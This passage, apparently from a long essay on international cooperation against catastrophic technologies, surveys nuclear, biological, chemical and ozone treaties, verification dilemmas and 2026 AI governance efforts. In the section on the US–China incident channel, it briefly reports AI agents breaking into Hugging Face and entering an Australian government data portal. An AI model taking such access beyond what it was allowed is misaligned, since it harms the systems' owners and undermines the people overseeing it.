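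| Engineered pathogens | inventing a vaccine | – | preventing a release | not building biological weapons | common rules for reporting outbreaks |
| Nuclear weapons | – | – | guarding bomb material against theft | limiting arsenals | crisis hotlines |
| Advanced AI | inventing a safety method | – | keeping dangerous systems from thieves | not racing | common safety tests |

Barrett classed defence against a bioterrorist attack as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released in any country would threaten all the others. He expected governments to spend too little on prevention, because each gets only part of the worldwide benefit and cannot count on its neighbours to be as careful. He expected them to spend relatively more on limiting the damage at home, for example by stockpiling vaccines. Secrecy makes this worse. China at first concealed the outbreak of the lung disease SARS, which spread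 around the world within weeks. China had no legal duty to report it, because the international health rules then in force covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever.

Advanced AI is harder to classify, because much depends on facts that nobody yet knows. If only a few companies with enormous data centres can build the most dangerous systems, the main problem is mutual restraint among them and their governments, much as with nuclear arsenals. If anyone can run a stolen copy on ordinary computers, the problem is closer to that of pathogens, and one careless company could undo everyone else's precautions. A laboratory that found a reliable way to make such systems safe could publish it for all to use, which would be a best effort. But if the method made systems slower or more expensive, the laboratory's rivals would still have to agree to adopt it.

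The scheme also assumes that everyone wants the good in question. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, criticised Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods when it was unclear how many people wanted them. The same objection applies to slowing AI down. A government that expects AI to make its country rich and secure may see a slowdown as a loss, in which case it is not free riding if it refuses to take part.

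### Who would do the damage, and why

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom sorted dangerous technologies by who would cause a catastrophe and why. He assumed a world like the present one, in which police cannot reliably stop every small group, states have no dependable way to act together, and people's motives vary widely. Some people, whom he called the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if they suffered greatly for it.

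Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability arises when a technology puts mass destruction within reach of individuals or small groups. He imagined a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In reality, a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. A technology that is harder to use can also create this vulnerability if each use does more harm. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities might survive. If the same five could make a germ that kills billions, Bostrom thought civilization would probably end within a few years. Even a very rare motive would be enough, because if one person in a hundred million wanted to use such a weapon, about eighty people in a population of eight billion would want to.

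The economist Robin Hanson doubted that small groups are becoming able to do more harm over time. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post replying to Bostrom, he wrote that he had yet to see a data series showing such a trend, whether with guns, germs or computers. It is fair to ask for such data, but data on past attacks might give little warning of a sudden invention.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors have strong incentives to do enormous damage. Bostrom's example is a nuclear standoff in which striking first is safe. Since the mid-1960s, both superpowers have had enough well-protected weapons, many of them on submarines, to strike back after an attack. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, each side would have had reason to attack first. In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each do slight harm that adds up to a disaster. He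 imagined a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.

These types require different things of states. Governments can negotiate with each other over a first strike, but not with the apocalyptic residual, so a Type-1 danger requires each government to police its own territory and the others to make sure that it does.

Bostrom's remaining category, Type-0, covers only cases in which a technology carries a hidden danger and even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead with it, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. A similar mistake about a more dangerous technology could destroy even a perfectly united world.

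### The arithmetic of separate actors

Suppose that each of N actors has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − 0.99ᴺ

If each state independently had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 86 per cent for the 193 members of the United Nations, 8.6 per cent for the nine states with nuclear weapons, and 1 per cent for a single world state. On these figures, the growth of political scale would itself greatly reduce the risk.

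But the chances are not equal, because most governments have no means of causing a global catastrophe. If nine states have a 1 per cent chance each of causing one and the other 184 have none, then merging those 184 into one does not change the overall risk.

The states' risks are also not independent. If all nine relied on the same flawed software, and it failed either everywhere or nowhere, the total chance would be only 1 per cent. Rivalry raises the total by making each state less careful. If a race raised each state's yearly chance from 1 to 3 per cent, the total for nine would rise from 8.6 to 24 per cent. Ending the race would then greatly reduce the risk, even if the nine states remained separate.

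A world state might also be more dangerous than any of the states it replaced. If its yearly chance of causing a catastrophe were 10 per cent, perhaps because nobody could check its ruler, the world would be safer with the original nine states. The ruler's mistaken decisions would bind everyone, and there would be no independent government to refuse a flawed technology or try a safer one. Reducing the number of states to one would not make the world safe even if the yearly risk were 1 per cent, because the chance of a catastrophe within a century would still be 63 per cent.

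Merging states also doesn't change the number of laboratories and individuals. If a thousand laboratories each have a 0.01 per cent yearly chance of a catastrophic leak, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 9.5 per cent, whether they answer to 193 governments or to one. A common authority would help if it made the laboratories safer. Halving the chance at each laboratory would lower the overall chance to 4.9 per cent, but separate governments could achieve the same by enforcing the same standard. The number of states matters most for dangers that governments create, such as wars and arms races.

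### When retaliation is not enough

In the earlier tariff example, with payoffs of 5 for cheating, 3 for cooperation and 1 under retaliation, a government had reason to cooperate if its weight on the next round was at least 0.5. If a secret weapons programme raises the gain from cheating from 5 to 20, the required weight rises to (20 − 3)/(20 − 1), or 0.89. If the programme also stays hidden for five rounds, the required weight rises to 0.98. Few governments facing an election or a rival's arms build-up value the future that highly.

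Retaliation fails if the cheater gains a weapon that lets it disarm everyone else. The cheater can then keep collecting 20 instead of 3, and the threat of retaliation cannot deter it, however much it values future payoffs. Barrett (1999) called decentralisation "fatal to the collective good" in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and an irreversible first violation turns a repeated game into something close to that. Canada could wait more than six years for permission to retaliate over meat labels because it still had cattle to sell at the end, but a later ruling cannot reverse a lost war or bring back people killed in an epidemic.

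Retaliation is also difficult when many states share a good. Barrett argues in the chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods that a threat must be severe and credible, and that these requirements conflict more as the number of countries grows. In trade, Brazil can punish Japan by taxing Japanese cars. But if one country lets its laboratories become careless, the others would be foolish to punish it by relaxing their own safety rules. They would need a different penalty, such as trade sanctions, and the willingness to bear its cost. After the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, other countries went ahead with their own cuts instead of withdrawing them in protest.

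### The dilemma of inspection

States can try to catch cheating before it does irreversible harm. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why even a state that intends to comply may find this unacceptable. Inspections thorough enough to detect a banned weapon may also reveal where a country's defences are weak. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would gain by attacking or by arming against what it has seen. In some cases no level of inspection meets both conditions.

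In their model, this conflict is the only obstacle to an agreement. If inspections revealed only whether each state was complying, two states could always find an agreement that suited both, even if they were bitter enemies and cheating was very tempting. Monitoring would not have to be perfect, because each side would lose something by ending the agreement.

Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept inspectors out of presidential palaces and away from the security service that had hidden the weapons, because the same service protected Saddam Hussein. He had reason to fear the inspections, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence of hidden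 weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

The difficulty of arms control varies with the technology. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections, because spies could easily see such large ships during the years it took to build them. They could not agree on aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon turn out bombers. The British also opposed inspections because they did not want France to discover how few military supplies they had. Banning both civilian and military motor vehicles would have made tanks easier to control, as Coe and Vaynman observe, but it would have badly damaged the civilian economy.

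By these criteria, advanced AI has features of both battleships and aircraft. Satellites can find a very large data centre without the owner's consent. But the same chips can run a hospital's software or help design a weapon, and an inspector who looked closely at what they were running could learn commercial and military secrets. Pathogens are harder to monitor in one respect, because the laboratories needed can be small and look like vaccine laboratories.

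Better inspection methods can ease the dilemma. In talks about medium-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The two sides later settled on more limited visits and a sensor at a factory gate, which could detect whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the others. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a neutral inspector who reports only whether a state has complied, but both sides would have to trust that spies had not infiltrated the inspector's staff. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger 2024) still counts proving compliance without inviting espionage among the main technical challenges.

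Some critics think detection would achieve little anyway. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that hostile governments will not limit weapons they consider essential, and that the US government often ignores violations to preserve an agreement. Coe and Vaynman would answer that hostile governments can still comply with an agreement if cheating would harm them more than it helps. But they assume in their model that the inspecting side responds when it detects a violation. If a government expects its opponents to ignore violations, more thorough inspections will not deter it from cheating.

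### When restraint is each state's own interest

Fear of a technology can sometimes restrain states without inspectors or the threat of retaliation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. If they had shown that it certainly would, any government that believed them would have had a compelling reason not to test a bomb, whatever its enemies did. But Bostrom asks what would have happened if the calculations had left a 1 per cent chance of ignition and it would have taken ten more years of study to settle the matter. The Americans might well have gone ahead for fear that Germany would do so first.

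To adapt the tariff example to this choice, suppose that a state gives the next round a weight of 0.95, and that cheating either wins it a permanent advantage of 20 a round or, after the first round, causes a disaster that leaves it with nothing. Restraint is the better choice only if the state puts the chance of disaster at 89 per cent or more. If the advantage is only 5 a round, 42 per cent is enough. Counting the disaster as worse than nothing would lower both figures, but a state would still need a strong fear of disaster to give up a large advantage.

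Uncertainty also weakens restraint when many states contribute to a danger. Barrett found in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that a treaty can easily coordinate states if they know exactly where the threshold for a catastrophe lies and the stakes are high enough. Suppose ten states will each lose 10 unless all of them make a cut that costs 1. If nine have made the cut, the tenth will pay 1 to avoid losing 10. Each state only needs to be confident that the others will make the cut, as with a shared convention.

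Now suppose that nobody knows how many cuts are necessary, and that each one lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A cut is then worth 5 to all ten states together but only 0.5 to the state that makes it, which is less than its cost, so the same danger becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Climate negotiations and approaching catastrophes* (2012), announcing a talk by Barrett, describes how such states may set a weak collective target, pledge less than it requires, and then do even less than they pledged. Barrett and a colleague later tested a system of public pledges in a laboratory game. According to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, the players promised more under this system, but mostly gave less than they had promised and barely more than they gave without it.

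Nuclear war is the best real example of a shared fear. In Geneva in 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) describes how arms negotiations became a standard part of diplomacy between the rivals. But Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers also used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance, because they thought such challenges could lead to war between them. Two dominant states may find it easier to act on a common fear than a larger group in which some members want to change the international order.

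Fear of retaliation may also fail eventually. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considers it too much to expect nuclear deterrence to work without fail for another eighty years. Even a 1 per cent chance of failure each year would mean about a 55 per cent chance of at least one failure over that time.

A state that breaks rules on engineered pathogens or advanced AI may have less to fear than one that starts a nuclear war. Retaliation for attacking a nuclear-armed enemy is fairly predictable, whereas a reckless experiment causes harm only if there is an accident. Governments can disagree widely about how likely an accident is, and those with the most to gain have a reason to believe the lower estimates. Research that narrowed this disagreement could make restraint easier to sustain if it confirmed the danger. If it showed the risk to be real but small, states would still need some way to restrain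 each other.

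## What treaties on dangerous technologies have achieved

Governments have tried to restrain each other with treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and on the gases that damage the ozone layer. Nearly every state has joined all four agreements below, so membership alone cannot explain why some have worked better than others.

| Agreement | What members give up | Members | Who checks |
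|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | nuclear weapons, except for five states | 191 | International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | biological weapons | about 190 | nobody |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | chemical weapons | 193 | its own inspectors |
| Montreal Protocol (1987) | most uses of ozone-depleting gases | 198 | members' reports and air measurements |

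### Nuclear weapons and the nine states that have them

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970, long after governments had failed to agree on a 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy. It recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested bombs before 1967. These five promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. A member may leave on three months' notice, but *The NPT learning from a longtermist success links* points out that only North Korea has done so.

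Nuclear inspection is mostly bookkeeping. Each government declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where. Inspectors measure the material and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone moves it between visits. They aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, go missing.

At first, inspectors looked mainly at places that governments had declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium at a site where inspectors regularly visited its reactors. The IAEA responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 states have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

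In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine have them, and *Durable institution under fire?* argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty helped keep the number low. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. But Kennedy's figure was a warning, so the difference between it and today's total does not measure the treaty's effect.

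CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* summarises the pessimists' view that states joined because they did not want nuclear weapons anyway. Downs and colleagues raised the same objection about treaties in general. A randomised experiment could settle the matter, but leaders decide for themselves whether to join, as CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains. In 2016, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this by accounting for how willing states were to join treaties in general, and still found that members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. However, almost every state has now joined, so few non-members remain for comparison, and they are unusual countries.

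American pressure also kept down the number of nuclear-armed states. South Korea and Taiwan worked towards nuclear weapons in the 1970s and stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. The treaty made such pressure easier to apply, because the United States could cite a country's promise not to build nuclear weapons and inspectors could check whether it was keeping that promise. The treaty's effect is therefore hard to separate from that of American power.

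*The NPT learning from a longtermist success links* also says that no country has managed to produce nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. North Korea is a near exception. In 1992 inspectors found that its declaration did not match their samples, and American intelligence soon judged that it might have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments found no way to stop the programme in the fourteen years between the inspectors' discovery and the test.

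In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States bombed several of them nine days later. The attacks heavily damaged the sites, but afterwards inspectors could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, far above the level that power stations normally use.

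The dispute over Iran helped prevent consensus at the treaty's review conference in May 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran must never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus, so he did not put the text forward. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the drafters had by then already removed language expressing concern about North Korea and a call for new American–Russian arms talks.

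The 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to end without a final document. The last to agree on one was in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), and the next is due in 2031, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026). Do Hung Viet, who presided over the 2026 conference, called the outcome "disastrous for this regime". But the members' legal duties remain the same, and inspections do not depend on a final document. More states leaving the treaty, as North Korea did, would be a better sign of collapse.

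The treaty has done less to make the five recognised nuclear powers disarm. The world had about 12,200 nuclear warheads in January 2025, down from roughly 70,000 in 1986. The United States and Russia made most of the cuts and still hold 90 per cent of the total. New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and allowed 18 inspections a year.

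The two sides carried out 328 inspections before the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Donald Trump called for a new treaty instead. Without inspections, each side has to rely more on satellites and spies, which can count missile silos far more easily than the warheads on each missile.

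### Biological weapons and pandemics

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful purpose. It has no inspectors, and about four people staff its support office. A member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

The Soviet Union helped sponsor the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its own weapons programme. From 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Western officials were suspicious but did not learn the full scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik,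 defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

In its early years, the Biological Weapons Convention probably did little to change either superpower's behaviour. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its nuclear arsenal made them seem unnecessary, and the Soviet Union continued its programme.

Negotiators worked on an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials said that inspections would miss cheats yet expose commercial and defence secrets, which is much the same dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe. A new working group began discussing compliance and verification in 2023 but had not agreed on a set of measures by the end of 2025. In September 2025 Trump told the United Nations that his government would lead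 an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how the system would get access to secret laboratories.

The convention is aimed mainly at governments, but a small group might also try to make a pathogen. Some companies that make synthetic DNA to order check for dangerous sequences. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* warns that a seller anywhere who skips this check could become a safe haven. It argues that states could require screening under existing law, including Security Council Resolution 1540, but would probably find it hard to agree on new duties. The resolution, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to keep nuclear, biological and chemical weapons from terrorists and other private groups. It binds all UN members without separate ratification, so the Security Council has acted a little like a world legislature in this area.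 National governments must still enforce it, and many have weak laws or few inspectors.

The World Health Organization's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, without the United States. Under the agreement, governments should improve disease surveillance and laboratory safety, and participating vaccine makers would set aside a fifth of their production for the organisation during a pandemic. The organisation gains no power to order lockdowns or vaccinations. Members left the hardest question, how countries should share dangerous pathogens and the vaccines that companies develop from them, to a later annex. They had to settle the annex before the agreement could open for signature, and the agreement then needed 60 ratifications to take effect. Even in full force, it would mostly help countries detect and survive outbreaks, and it provides no inspectors to look for weapons programmes.

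### Inspected destruction of chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans a whole class of weapons for all its members, including the great powers. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has about 500 staff. Members declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons and destroyed them while inspectors watched. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline.

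Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, because some ingredients of nerve gas have civilian uses. A plant may cover sensitive equipment during a visit if it shows in another way that it is complying. This arrangement, called managed access, makes it easier to check compliance without exposing secrets. American chemical companies supported the treaty, partly because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

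Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop it. No member has ever made such a demand. The destruction of the declared stocks is therefore much stronger evidence that inspectors can monitor a government that is willing to disarm than that they can expose one that secretly keeps its weapons.

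Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus that August. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had carried them out of the country by June 2014. But Syria had not declared everything, and in April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun, killing more than 80 people.

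Investigators from the OPCW and the United Nations blamed the Syrian government. In November 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of their mandate. The convention's members then voted by a large majority to let the OPCW itself identify attackers, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. These votes showed that an organisation can get around one powerful country's veto if its rules allow majority decisions. But the penalty was mild, and inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, in December 2024.

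The removal in 2014 still took most of the declared chemical weapons out of Syria during its civil war. Without it, Syria would probably have had far more sarin to use in 2017. Military threats and Russian influence also contributed to the removal, which inspectors could not have achieved alone.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments agreed in Montreal to cut CFC production by half, and they soon decided to end almost all of it.

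The Montreal Protocol bans members from trading the controlled gases with non-members. As more countries joined, those outside lost more suppliers and customers, so staying out became increasingly costly. Poorer members got about ten extra years to comply, and a fund that rich countries pay into has spent more than $4 billion helping them switch to other chemicals. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed to create the fund.

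The protocol also lets members vote to tighten the limits on gases it already covers. Passing a change takes a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both the rich and the developing countries, and the new limits then bind every member, including those that voted against them. In this narrow field, the members have made rules much as the European Union does.

The Montreal Protocol's results are unusually easy to measure. *Lessons for COP30* reports that the treaty's members have phased out 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040. Air measurements have also exposed cheating without anyone needing permission to inspect a factory. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Instruments in South Korea and Japan helped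 trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action, and emissions soon fell again.

Governments also had exceptionally strong reasons to stop using these gases. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the 1980s that cuts like those in the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it nearly $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from fewer cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, so consumers did not have to give up refrigerators. A government that gives up a powerful weapon may have no harmless replacement for it. The ozone treaty therefore shows how much trade rules, money and good measurement can help when a technology is replaceable, but it is a weak precedent for technologies whose owners expect large advantages from keeping them.

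### Rules for AI in late 2026

No treaty limits how powerful an AI system a state or company may build, and the EU's AI Act is only regional law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in 2024. The convention mainly protects human rights and democracy, and states need not apply it to national security.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's annual summaries of research must not prescribe policy, and neither body deals with military AI. The two bodies could help governments agree on how large the risks are, but they cannot require anyone to stop a dangerous experiment.

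The United States and China, home to most of the leading AI companies, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue their talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first round of talks that month. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House called the arrangement the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the dialogue would meet by November.

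Such a channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government data portal. If an American or Chinese agent did the same to a power company in the other country, the government of the agent's country would need to assure the other quickly that it had not ordered an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes investor Stephen Wu asking what would count as an incident and who would staff each end of the line.

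Both governments would first have to learn about incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each would need to make its companies report serious cases, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. A Chinese commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the November talks to cover common definitions of serious risk and reporting deadlines, and called for consequences when a side fails to report. The consequences would be the most demanding part, because an honest report might embarrass a government or reveal how advanced its systems are.

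Bessent's aims were more modest. Before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, he said the two sides would exchange methods for testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in command. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he also wanted no illusions about their differences. UDN reported that the next formal round would be on 27 November. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

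Neither notification nor an exchange of testing methods would limit what either country builds. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told the Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump felt freer to talk because Trump believed the United States was ahead. If so, the talks could become harder when China catches up, but the United States would also have more reason to want limits.

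On 29 September 2026 the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with Trump at the White House. The Associated Press reported that it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. No court can enforce the accord, and no Chinese developer signed it.

Some developers want to go further. In an essay published that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and eventually global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the aim and promised to accept such evaluators too, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. A company can accept evaluators whatever its rivals do, but a slowdown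 requires rivals to take part, and in the United States an agreement among competitors to hold back products could also break competition law. The call is evidence that some leading companies see the race as dangerous, but they have not yet found a way to slow down together.

### A draft treaty to limit AI training

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the amount at which the EU presumes a model poses a systemic risk. They would allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations only under supervision.

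Members would start verification by tracking new chips from the factory, locating existing ones, and moving every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a registered site. Inspectors there would check what the chips were doing. Governments would also use satellites and intelligence to look for hidden data centres, and would protect whistleblowers.

A rough calculation shows why the draft regulates such small clusters. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice might reach 40 per cent of that. At that rate, sixteen of them would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations. A hundred hidden clusters of that size could do it in 18 days if they worked together without losing speed. In practice they would be a good deal slower, but a government with thousands of unregistered chips could still break the limit fairly quickly.

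AI chips resemble bomb material in that only a few companies can make the best ones and advanced factories are hard to hide. But companies had made millions of powerful AI chips before anyone tried to track them all, and a computer program is much easier to copy than plutonium. Better methods can also achieve the same result with less computation, so the draft bans some research as well. Compliance with that ban would be much harder to check, because a few researchers can develop an idea without a data centre, and inspectors would have to question them about their work.

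The draft's limits would also require companies to give up far more than the White House accord does. Many current models exceed those limits, so governments would be asking their most valuable companies to abandon their main line of development. Anyone who does not believe superintelligence is near, or thinks it can be controlled, has little reason to accept. The proposal shows what a verified halt might involve, but governments are not negotiating it.

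### Measuring treaties across fields

These cases are few and well known, so they may not be typical of treaties in general. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, tried to assess treaties more systematically. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records, and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects statistically. Mathieu Poirier, one of the researchers, told Nautilus (*Do International Treaties Work*) that only about 82 of these studies gave enough detail for their results to be combined. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

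The studies measured very different things, such as trade, pollution and child labour. To compare and combine the results, the researchers converted them into Z-statistics, which divide an estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. An effect of 6 with a standard error of 3 gives a Z of 2, as does an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1. A high Z may therefore reflect a precise study as much as a large benefit.

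Only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security showed no significant overall benefit. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, the researchers' published plan, had already listed comparisons by policy field and by enforcement, so they had not simply searched the results for a pattern.

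Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only treaty design choice associated with better results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion as examples of enforcement. Procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency were not associated with better results. Detecting violations may not be enough, since inspectors found evidence against North Korea and Syria but other members could not make either country comply. However, adding sanctions may not make a treaty work, because states may accept sanctions mainly where they already intend to cooperate, and a state that fears them can refuse to join.

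Treaties also seemed to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that large groups weaken a text until everyone can accept it. This is mildly encouraging for agreements on the most expensive AI systems, which might need only a few countries at first, but less so for agreements on biological weapons, where one careless or hostile country outside the agreement could undo its benefits.

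The effects of treaties appeared larger when studies measured them from the date of signing. According to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the effects were much smaller after ratification and absent when a treaty took legal force. Hoffman and colleagues think that negotiating and signing a treaty changes what governments regard as normal. Or governments may sign after they have already decided to change their policy, in which case studies would credit the treaty with the effects of an earlier decision.

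The same problem affects the most alarming result, that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may have signed it to look respectable. Conditions in those countries might have worsened without the treaty. Researchers tried to allow for such differences in the underlying studies, but they could not assign treaties at random, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that the evidence needs to improve.

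The research is also limited to 53 treaties, those that somebody had studied with suitable data. *Lessons for COP30* describes it as an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that number is an estimate of how many treaties exist. Averaging the effects of treaties in a field can also hide a success such as the Montreal Protocol. The lack of a significant effect for security treaties may mean that the treaties did nothing, or that the studies were too few and too imprecise to detect an effect.

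Averted disasters are especially hard to detect. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, an enormous benefit. The chance of fifty years without a nuclear war would be about 61 per cent without the treaty and 78 per cent with it. Someone who initially thought the treaty was as likely to have this effect as to have none should, after fifty years without a nuclear war, be only 56 per cent confident that it had worked. Trade economists can detect much smaller effects because they have customs records for thousands of pairs of countries every year.

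## Whether one world authority is needed

A world authority with enough force could have made North Korea and Syria keep the weapons treaties they broke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of world government question whether it is feasible, desirable or necessary. Whether it is desirable or necessary matters even if it is a long way off, because governments can design limited agreements as steps towards a world authority or as a substitute for one.

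### Problems that separate states may never solve

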